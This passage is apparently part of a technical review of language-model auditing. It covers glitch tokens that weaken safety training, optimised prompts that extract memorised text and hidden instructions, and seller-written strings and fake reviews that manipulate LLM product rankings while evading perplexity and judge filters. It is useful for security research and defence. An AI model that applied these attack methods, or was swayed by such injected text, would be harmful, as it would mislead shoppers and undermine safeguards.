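Newer work reports far higher numbers, largely because it uses a looser definition. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, 11.9% of tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and 19.5% in Mistral-7B are glitches. Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026, about 40 times the number Land and Bartolo confirmed for Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size. Many models are bad at spelling and counting characters even in familiar words, so most of these tokens are probably not under-trained.

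The repair that Tang and colleagues propose gives better evidence that the tokens cause the errors. It replaces each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters, leaving the text and the model unchanged. In their example, a model mistook "fortawesome", an icon maker, for a game about building forts, but answered correctly with the replacement tokens. After the repair, an average of 85% of the glitch tokens passed all three tasks in prompts that were not used to choose the replacements.

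Glitch tokens can also weaken safety training. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when these tokens were inserted into 1,000 harmful requests per model, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe, and that the repair cut this to 6.1%. The text was the same both times, so the difference of 17 percentage points comes from the tokens. The paper also reports that the effects carry over between model families and that the team informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

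The evidence about current commercial models is weaker. GPT-5 shares its vocabulary with gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used unusual embeddings in gpt-oss to find tokens to try on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word in Malayalam. These tokens had unusually long embeddings rather than short ones, and a commenter warned that many things affect an embedding's length.

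Finke also asked the OpenAI models to translate 50 unusual Chinese tokens, many of them from spam and adult websites. GPT-5 understood some of them, which suggests they had appeared in its training data. Claude 4, the control, translated all 50 correctly, so the tokens were not too obscure to translate.

Tang and colleagues say that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite only a forum post and a user's report of a repetition loop. In the forum post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), the odd replies follow a message that refers to text below it but doesn't include that text. Hruss suggests that the model fills in the missing text. Nothing in the post links the replies to a faulty token.

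### Memorised text

An auditor can also search for text that a model has memorised. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given passage exactly. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt

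If a 10-token prompt yields a 40-token passage, the ratio is 4. The researchers count a passage as memorised if the ratio is above 1, reasoning that whatever the prompt doesn't supply must come from the model's weights.

The program starts with five random tokens and runs greedy coordinate gradient for up to 200 steps. If the model produces the passage, the program tries again with one fewer token. If not, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. It stops when it has narrowed down the prompt length. A better search might find a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio of passage length to prompt length is a lower bound.

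On Pythia-1.4B, 47% of 100 famous quotations had a ratio above 1. After ChatGPT paraphrased them, the share fell to 11%, which suggests that the test mostly detects exact wording. None of the 100 random token sequences had a ratio above 1, and neither did any of the sentences from news articles published after the model's training. Random substitution gave the same pattern as the gradient search.

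The test can also reveal text that a developer has tried to hide. The researchers instructed a chat model not to give famous quotations, and it refused when asked, but short optimised prompts still produced all five quotations they tried. They also trained a small model to forget facts about invented authors. After 16 steps it could complete none of the answers exactly, but a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1.

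### Recalling a passage or creating it

A search that can force almost any output might construct the passage rather than get the model to recall it. The random sequences do little to rule this out. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one output, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 50,000 times as many 10-token outputs as shorter prompts, so at most about one random sequence in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1. The news articles are a better control because ordinary sentences are much more predictable.

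By a rough calculation, one optimised token can in principle specify two or three tokens of ordinary text. Choosing one token from 32,000 conveys about 15 bits, while ordinary prompts averaged about 6 bits per token (a log-perplexity of 4.10) in Cherepanova and Zou's measurements. A prompt therefore has plenty of room to spell out the passage at a ratio of 1.2, but not at a ratio of 4. Real searches use this room inefficiently, which is probably why the news sentences failed.

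In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found a 22-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a 23-token statement by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, even though he made the statement in 2026, long after the model was trained. The ratio of statement length to prompt length was 1.05, compared with 1.21 for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The prompt for the Brunson statement contained several of the statement's words, so the search had put part of the answer in the prompt.

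This counterexample is slightly weaker than it looks because the researchers had relaxed the rule for success, requiring only an average probability of 0.9 per token. Over 23 tokens, this guarantees a probability of just 9% for the whole sentence, and greedy decoding might not produce it. They had changed the rule because, in 11 of 16 runs, the original program reported success even though the model did not produce the passage when it generated text normally.

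A high ratio can also come from computation. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that a short request to count from 1 to 1,000 yields thousands of tokens that the model need not have memorised.

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing every passage with similar passages that the model can't have seen. The auditor runs the same search on N such controls and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

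If none of 99 controls scores as high as the passage, p is 0.01. If copying from the prompt raises the controls' scores as much as the passage's, the test yields no positive result. The researchers showed this with an extreme case, asking a model to repeat a text. The model succeeded with 70.1% of the texts from its training data and 70.6% of newer ones.

Such comparisons also correct simpler tests of memorisation. Given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, OLMo 2 32B reproduced all of the next ten tokens 7.5% of the time. It did the same for about 1.8% of comparable newer passages, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction.

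The controls have to be new to the model, which is hard to guarantee. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can learn to complete a text exactly after a few training steps on altered material that contains none of the text's word sequences above a set length. Someone checking for exact overlap would have concluded that the model had not seen the text.

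These tests all start from a known passage, but *Retracing the Past* (2025) doesn't need one. It instead optimises prompts to keep the model's next-token predictions uncertain, because models emit training text more often in that state. The auditor then has to check whether the output came from the training data.

### Unwanted behaviour

Searches can look for more than quotations and glitch tokens. Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*. Their optimised strings made chat models reveal their hidden instructions, send users to a chosen web address, or write until they reached the length limit. They traced part of the problem to glitch tokens, and Land and Bartolo later confirmed several of the tokens that Geiping's team had found in Llama 2.

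Each of those searches had a fixed goal. An auditor often knows only the kind of behaviour to look for, such as a French prompt that gets an English answer, and not the exact words of either. Jones and colleagues designed their 2023 algorithm, ARCA, for this case. It changes the prompt x and the output o together to maximise

φ(x, o) + λ log P(o | x)

The first term scores the behaviour, in this case how French the prompt is and how English the output is. The second makes sure the model would produce the output, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

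ARCA goes through the tokens of the prompt and the output one at a time. For a token in the output, one forward pass gives the exact probability of every possible replacement, given the tokens before it. ARCA uses gradients only to estimate how each replacement would affect the tokens after it. It adds the two parts, computes the true score of the best candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. A plain gradient search would miss the first part, and its gradient for the last output token would be zero.

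On GPT-2, the search found hundreds of prompts that led to toxic statements about celebrities, and many of these prompts had similar effects on GPT-3. The usefulness of such an audit depends on how well its scoring formula describes the behaviour. In the search for French prompts with English continuations, the score checked only individual words, so the prompts it found were strings of French words rather than sentences. They show that GPT-2 can switch languages after garbled French, but they are weak evidence of what a French speaker would see.

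More recent work trains a second model to write the prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), the investigator model receives a target, either an exact text or a description of a behaviour, and writes a prompt meant to produce it. Training rewards prompts that make the target likely, read like natural text and differ from one another. Ideally, the investigator would write each prompt with the probability that Bayes' rule assigns it given the target, the same rule that *BayesPrompt* applies to one prompt at a time. Training an investigator takes more compute at first, but afterwards it can propose prompts for a new target without a new search. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) studies the same problem in conversations with several turns.

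### Strange strings and realistic prompts

An ordinary question that occasionally causes a mistake may matter more to users than a strange string that usually does. Suppose a service answers 100 million prompts a day, and one in 100,000 uses a phrasing that causes a dangerous mistake 2% of the time. That phrasing causes 20 mistakes a day. An optimised string that causes the same mistake 95% of the time causes none if nobody types it. It can start causing them once an attacker publishes it or hides it in a web page that the model will read.

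An attack can draw far more memorised text out of a model than natural requests do. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares natural requests with an attack that supplies the beginning of a training document. Natural requests scored between 0.02 and 0.20 on a scale where 0.5 means that they bring out as much nearly exact training text as the attack. With no prompt at all, however, the open model OLMo 3 scored 0.74, which is more than the attack brought out, so an auditor who tried only the attack would have underestimated what the model reproduces unprompted.

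The investigator's training rewards text to which another language model assigns high probability, but a fluent prompt can still be one that no user would ever write. Some odd-looking inputs, meanwhile, are realistic. A programmer could easily type "Fortawesome", for example. To estimate how often users will meet a problem, the auditor needs a sample of real prompts or a forecast based on one.

### Fingerprints and silent updates

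Glitch tokens can also help identify a model. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's commercial "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This was consistent with a leaked early version, which had suggested that Mistral built the model on Llama 2 70B. Some tokens from the published Claude 2 vocabulary caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which is consistent with signs that Anthropic had changed the vocabulary.

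This kind of fingerprint identifies a vocabulary more than a particular model, since several developers may use the same vocabulary. A more specific fingerprint would be an optimised string that makes one model answer "Lisbon" and leaves all others unaffected. Transfer makes such a string harder to find, because the search would have to reject candidates that also work on related models. The fingerprint could also stop working after a small update to the model.

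For detecting updates, that fragility is useful. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest probability. If only two tokens matter and their logits differ by d, the first one's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a tie, d is zero and each token appears half the time. Suppose T is 0.01 and an update moves d to 0.05. The first token now appears 99.3% of the time, and a handful of answers is enough to notice. If d had been 2 before the update, the first token would have appeared practically every time both before and after.

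The method needs only the output tokens. The researchers found border inputs easily for most of the services they tested. Their test performed as well as the best methods that read log-probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as existing methods. It detects that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the model got better or worse. Rounding differences between servers also have the largest effect on border inputs, so the tester has to measure the normal variation first.

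### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors who can only send queries lack the most powerful tools. Auditors who have the weights can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal activations and train it further to bring out hidden behaviour. The paper also argues for giving auditors information such as the training data and the developer's own test results.

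Several of the searches above support this argument. Ranking tokens by their embeddings, ARCA, and the gradient search for the shortest prompt all require the model's weights. Finke could pick out tokens to try on GPT-5 only because OpenAI had released a related model. Finding nothing is also better evidence against a hidden weakness when the search is a strong one.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* replies that query access has its own advantages. The same tests work on any kind of model, auditors can easily repeat them, and they avoid some of the risks of giving out more access. The paper doesn't settle when an audit needs more than query access. Rauba and colleagues point out that many deployed systems allow only queries and that auditors need methods for them now. Their test of each word's influence uses only queries, as does the search for border inputs.

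Access to the weights can't replace queries to the running service, because users also depend on the software around the model. The repair in *GlitchPatch*, for example, changes only the tokens that the software sends to the model. An auditor who examined only the weights would therefore report thousands of glitch tokens that no longer affect anyone. Queries alone might never reveal that the model still has them.

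## Trials on product recommendations and commercial services

Online shops and search engines use language models to recommend products. The model reads several product descriptions and ranks the products. Sellers write many of these descriptions, so a seller can add a string to one to try to raise the product's rank. Rankings are convenient for studying attacks because the result is a number and the seller's motive is obvious.

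### The coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave the open model Llama-2 a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They added a string to one machine's description and optimised the string with 2,000 rounds of greedy coordinate gradient. The target output was the number 1 followed by the machine's name.

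One of the two target machines cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. After 100 rounds of the search, the model listed it first, and with the finished string it came first in most of 200 runs. The other machine cost $89 and usually came second, but the string moved it to first place most of the time.

In these runs the products always appeared in the same order. When the researchers shuffled them, the string raised the rank of the $199 machine in about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the rest. For the $89 machine, it lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. The search had evidently fitted the strings to one arrangement of the prompt. Strings worked much more reliably when the researchers also shuffled the products during the search. The researchers compared each string only with the unaltered description, so a random string might produce part of the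 same effect.

### Strings that read like product descriptions

A shop could easily filter out strings of nonsense, so later methods also try to make the text readable. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, search for text that minimises a weighted sum:

total = 50 × ranking loss + 1 × fluency loss + 5 × keyword penalty

The ranking loss is the token-forcing loss for a list that begins with the target product. The fluency loss is high when the text differs from what the model would write, and the keyword penalty discourages phrases such as "top choice". The program keeps a score for every possible token at each position instead of swapping tokens. It adjusts the scores over 2,000 small steps that follow the gradient, with some random noise, and then picks the highest-scoring tokens.

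On Llama-3.1-8B, the target product's average rank in lists of ten was 1.46, compared with 3.50 for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method. The added text had a perplexity of 76, compared with 2,449 for theirs. In a smaller test on coffee machines, about 6% of the texts contained a banned promotional term. The share was 62% when the researchers optimised only the ranking and 88% when they gave fluency more weight. Promotional language was apparently the easiest way to raise a product's rank with readable text.

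Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, write the text from left to right, one token at a time. Xing and colleagues published the method, Rank Anything First (RAF), at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026. It chooses each token in two stages:

1. Combine the gradient of the ranking loss with the model's own probability for each token, and shortlist the 512 most promising.
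2. Compute the true ranking loss and readability of each shortlisted token, then draw one at random, favouring those with the best combined score.

The weight on readability in the second stage changes from token to token:

weight = 2 × (H_max − H) / H_max

Here H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and H_max is its highest possible value, which is 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the next token is fairly predictable and H is 2.6, the weight is 1.5. If many tokens would fit and H is 7.8, the weight is 0.5, so the search can more easily pick a token that helps the product.

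Across three kinds of product, RAF gave an average rank of 3.69 on Llama-3.1-8B. With ten products in random order, the average without any added text should be about 5.5. Optimising the ranking alone gave 5.01. As a control, optimising readability alone gave 5.81, so extra readable text did not help by itself.

Some of the added text had no effect because it only continued the product description. The search also tended to produce the same stock phrases for different products, which a shop could detect by comparing listings. In one printed example, the added text describes a product as the winner of a prize for fiction. This text contains no gibberish, but it may work by misleading the model about the product.

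### The same methods in different tests

Published results for these methods disagree widely, even on the same data and model. The table shows average ranks on Llama-3.1-8B for the products Kumar and Lakkaraju's team released. A lower number is better for the seller.

| Method | Rank reported by Tang and colleagues | Rank reported by Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient (Kumar and Lakkaraju) | 3.50 | 6.46 |
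| StealthRank | 1.46 | 6.41 |
| RAF | | 3.69 |

In the second test, the two older methods did worse than one would expect with no string. Each team found that its own method worked best.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, give the best evidence on how much the measured gains depend on the test. They scored the texts produced by StealthRank's published program in two ways. With StealthRank's own evaluation program, the texts moved their products up by an average of 25% of the distance from last place to first. With a common test for all methods, the average was 5%. For Kumar and Lakkaraju's products, the average was 43% with the first test and 3% with the second. In a list of ten, those are gains of about four places and less than a third of a place.

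StealthRank's program puts the prompt in the format of an older Llama model, and it lists the products and words the request differently from the common test. The common test also takes the median rank over ten random orders. The researchers did not test these differences separately, so nobody knows which matters most. Xiyang Hu is a co-author of StealthRank, RAF and GEO-Bench, so the poor results did not come from a rival group.

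The common test covers 15 methods and 729 items, mostly products. The table gives some of the results on Llama-3.1-8B. The gain is how far an item rose in the ranking, as a share of the furthest it could have risen. The last two columns are for a defence in which another language model judges whether a description was written to influence a ranking.

| Method | Access needed | Average gain | Moved to first place | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after removing flagged text |
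|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy coordinate gradient | Weights | 1.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| RAF | Weights | 2.6% | 6% | 55% | −0.2% |
| StealthRank | Weights | 3.1% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| One attempt by another model, no feedback | None | 5.3% | 7% | 15% | 4.6% |
| General rewrite of the description | None | 12.5% | 22% | 31% | 10.8% |
| Tree search, Llama-3.1-8B writing | Queries | 17.9% | 24% | 60% | 7.4% |
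| Tree search, Qwen2.5-14B writing | Queries | 17.7% | 22% | 22% | 13.6% |

The methods with the most access did worst, but the gradient searches used their own prompts, while the tree search used the prompt used in the test. Nimase and colleagues chose this setup because an attacker with a copy of the model would still not know a shop's prompt. A gradient search on the shop's actual prompt might do much better. RAF also gained 18% on one of the five datasets, and the result for greedy coordinate gradient covers only 30 items.

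### CORE's strings and readable text

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, tested four commercial models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. They chose 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories, from pet supplies to electronics. For each product, they collected the ten results Amazon's search returned, then tried to move the last of the ten to the top of the model's list.

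Their method, CORE, has one version that adds a string of tokens and two that add readable text. To create the string, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in because they couldn't compute gradients on the commercial models. They showed it examples of the commercial model's recommendations to imitate and optimised a 20-token string on it for 2,000 steps.

The readable versions need only query access to the model that ranks the products. A model drafts an argument for the target product. The researchers add the draft to the product's description and ask for a ranking. If the ranking is too far from the desired one, a model revises the draft and the process repeats. One version is written as step-by-step reasoning about which product to buy, and the other as a customer review.

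The table shows the results for GPT-4o in the home and kitchen category. The perplexities are averages over all categories, and the raters' figures come from a separate study with 20 people.

| Added text | Reached first place | Reached the top five | Perplexity | Judged manipulated by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 31 | 12.0% |
| Token string | 33.0% | 55.0% | 1,527 | 98.5% |
| Reasoning | 81.0% | 92.0% | 72 | 62.1% |
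| Review | 79.0% | 89.5% | 32 | 18.4% |

Products with strings also ranked first in roughly a third of cases on the other three models. Across all models and categories, products with the better of the two readable versions ranked first 80.3% of the time, in the top three 86.6% and in the top five 91.4%. When Jin and colleagues tested all three kinds of text against each other, each on a different product, the product with the string came last in about 65% to 76% of trials.

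The readable text was more effective than the string, and the review was also much harder to notice, as raters suspected it only slightly more often than unaltered descriptions. But the printed review is deceptive even though it reads naturally, because it claims months of testing that never happened and disparages named rivals.

The size of these effects is less certain. The target product always started in last place, and the models mostly kept the order they were given, so the baseline was 0%. The researchers did not test a random string of the same length, so the 33% may include cases where any odd text would have had the same effect. They apparently revised each readable text on the same product list they used to score it. A held-out test with the products in new orders would probably give a lower rate than 80%.

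The raters' figures are also puzzling. If twenty people each judged five samples of each kind, they made 100 judgements per kind, so every percentage should be a whole number, yet one is given as 98.5%. That exact figure therefore deserves little weight, although people can clearly spot such strings.

### Products supplied by the researchers

Jin and colleagues copied product pages from Amazon, added the text to their copies and sent everything to the models through the companies' programming interfaces. They instructed the models to use only the information supplied. None of the models ranked products on a live shopping site, no shopper saw the altered descriptions, and Amazon's systems never processed them.

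These tests cover only what the model does once it has the altered description. A real seller's text would first have to pass the shop's checks, and a search engine would then have to retrieve the page, which the added text could make more or less likely. The model might also read only part of the page, or compare it with reviews on other sites.

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) describes a similar test on two commercial Claude models, using edits to web pages. One model proposes the edits and another judges the results. With the other sources held fixed, the edited item reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Those trials covered only eight combinations of question and model, so they are much weaker evidence than 124 independent trials. Plain statements that an item ranks first, and lists with the item already in place, generally worked better than commands to the model.

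### Searching a remote model by queries

An attacker without a model's weights can still search for adversarial strings by sending candidates to the service. In a method Hayase and colleagues described in 2024, the attacker uses a second model to choose candidates, then ranks them by the remote model's output probabilities. The second model can be a small open one, so the attacker can use its gradients to make a shortlist, as in greedy coordinate gradient.

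In the European capital example, the attacker would use the open model to shortlist swaps that should make "Lisbon" more likely, then try the best few on the remote model and keep the one that gives "Lisbon" the highest probability.

The cost depends mainly on how many candidates go to the remote model. Jin and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o imply that each round of their method costs about 1.3 cents. If each query cost that much, sending all 256,000 candidates of a full greedy coordinate gradient run would cost about $3,300. If the open model screened the 512 candidates in each round and sent only 16 to the remote model, the cost would fall to about $100.

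Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tried don't return the probabilities this method needs, and the rest list only the most likely tokens. A rare target output is usually missing from such a list, but rankings are easier to attack. A model asked to name the best of ten products has few sensible ways to begin its answer, so the target product will often be on the list of tokens even when the model is unlikely to choose it.

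If the service returns only text, the attacker has to rely on the rankings. Distinguishing a string that puts the product first 10% of the time from one that does so 5% of the time takes about 435 rankings per string, or roughly $11 for the pair at the same price, so testing thousands of strings this way would be expensive. The product's position in the list is more informative than whether it came first, since it also shows progress such as a move from ninth place to sixth.

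In GEO-Bench's tree search, a language model writes several pieces of text, and the search scores each by the product's average rank in two random orders. It keeps the five best, asks the model for variations on them, and repeats this for up to five levels. The search needed an average of 74 rankings per product, which would cost about $1 at the price above. CORE's readable versions needed three to five rounds and cost between 1 and 6 cents per product.

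Hiding probabilities and limiting the number of queries therefore hinder an attacker who tests thousands of token strings on the service far more than one who uses tree search to have a model write persuasive text. At 1,000 queries a day, a token search with 256,000 candidates would take more than eight months, while the tree search would take less than two hours.

### Transfer to commercial models

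An attacker could avoid these limits by searching on an open model and using the result on a commercial one, if the text transferred. Xing and colleagues tested this with text optimised for cameras on Llama-3.1-8B. The average rank was 3.37 on that model and between 3.32 and 3.92 on three other open models of similar size. On GPT-5.1 it was 5.76, slightly worse than the 5.5 expected without any added text. They call this partial effectiveness, but the GPT-5.1 result is no evidence that the text worked there. They also say they do not claim to compromise closed models reliably.

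The other results conflict. Jin and colleagues report that RAF's text, optimised on Llama-3.1-8B, moved the last product to first place 44.0% of the time on GPT-4o, and that greedy coordinate gradient did so 32.5% of the time. In GEO-Bench, Nimase and colleagues found gains of only 1.3% and −0.2% for the same two methods on GPT-4o mini. The two studies used different models and different tests. Jin and colleagues always started the target in last place, while Nimase and colleagues shuffled the products.

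The shuffled test better predicts an attacker's chance of success, because a seller doesn't control where the product appears. The fixed-order test may still be realistic for a shop that always passes search results to the model in the same order, where even a small effect could help a product near the bottom. A fair comparison would run the same strings in both tests, with random strings as controls.

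Readable text transfers more consistently. In GEO-Bench, text from the tree search on Llama-3.1-8B gained 17.9% on that model, 16.0% on Qwen2.5-14B, 18.7% on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on GPT-4o mini. In Jin and colleagues' test of CORE, reviews optimised on GPT-4o reached first place on the other three commercial models 58% to 68% of the time, compared with 78.5% to 83.5% for reviews optimised on each model. The transfer test is more demanding because the models tested played no part in the search.

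This is probably because different models respond to the same claims, such as that a product beats its rivals, whereas a token string may depend on details of one model and one prompt. Xing and colleagues similarly explain why their text transferred between open models better than StealthRank's.

### Perplexity filters

A shop can reject any description whose perplexity is too high. Jin and colleagues tested a limit of 50, while ordinary descriptions averaged about 30. The table shows how often the target product still ranked first on GPT-4o.

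| Added text | No filter | Perplexity limit | Filter for typical phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token string | 33.0% | 0% | 33.0% |
| Reasoning | 81.0% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Review | 79.0% | 72.5% | 56.0% |

The perplexity filter caught every token string but caught few of the reviews. In GEO-Bench, the rewritten descriptions and those with text from the tree search had lower perplexity than the originals, so a limit strict enough to catch them would tend to reject honest descriptions first.

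Computing perplexity takes only one forward pass for each new or changed description. The larger problem is that the filter also rejects legitimate descriptions, such as lists of part numbers or text in an unusual language. Jin and colleagues don't report how many unaltered descriptions their filters would remove. Their phrase filter checks for words as common as "first", "next" and "then", so it would probably reject a great many.

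They also report that a 4,000-word limit cut the reasoning text's success rate on GPT-4o from 81.0% to 31.0%. This is hard to explain, because writing such a text used only about 4,000 tokens over all the rounds, so hardly any of the descriptions should have exceeded the limit.

Nimase and colleagues measured how often filters wrongly flagged honest sellers' descriptions. They set their judge model to flag 6% of the original descriptions, the same share that a list of promotional keywords flagged. The judge caught all the StealthRank texts but only 31% of the general rewrites, and most of those had not helped their products. The keyword list caught 74% of the general rewrites. Using both filters together left the best attack with a gain of 8.1% and flagged 10% of the original descriptions.

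These thresholds also don't carry over well from one catalogue to another. One that flagged 5% of the originals in four datasets flagged 43% of those in the fifth. The detection rates may also be too optimistic, because no attacker in this test tried to fool the judge. An attacker's search could include the judge's verdict in its score, as StealthRank includes a keyword penalty.

### Rewording the descriptions

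A shop could also have a model reword every description before the ranking model reads it. This should work well against token strings, because rewording changes nearly every token, and changing a single token broke most of the strings that Cherepanova and Zou found. But those strings had to produce an exact sentence, so strings meant to change rankings may be less fragile. Jin and colleagues and Nimase and colleagues tested filters, but neither team tested rewording against these attacks.

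Rewording would be less effective against readable text, because a model that faithfully rewords a false claim about a prize will keep the claim. The rewording model also reads the seller's text, so the seller could write it to influence that model too.

Rewording takes one model call each time a seller changes a description, and it may lose details that buyers need. The style also matters because it can change the ranking. In GEO-Bench, giving a description an authoritative tone gained 8.3%, while making it more fluent or using simpler language gained at most 2%. A shop would do best to reword every product's description in the same plain style, because rewording only the suspicious ones might accidentally help or harm those products.

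Another option is to rank the products in several random orders and combine the results. This would weaken strings that depend on one arrangement of the prompt, like the first ones that Kumar and Lakkaraju found. But using ten orders takes ten times as much computation as using one, and the tree search still gained 17.9% in a test that used ten.

### Use outside research

Sellers try to influence these rankings. Nimase and colleagues describe generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing one's own content so that a language model shows it more prominently. Much of it resembles ordinary marketing, such as adding statistics or quotations. They also cite a 2024 study by Pfrommer and colleagues in which text from a tree search affected product rankings in working conversational search engines, so some readable attacks still work when the system includes a real retrieval step.

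None of these studies documents a seller using an optimised token string on a real listing. Sellers have little reason to, since a model can write more effective text for a few cents, and that text won't seem strange to customers. If some sellers used such strings anyway, a scan of public listings for text with very high perplexity should find many of them. Persuasive text written by a model is much harder to count because it looks like ordinary advertising.
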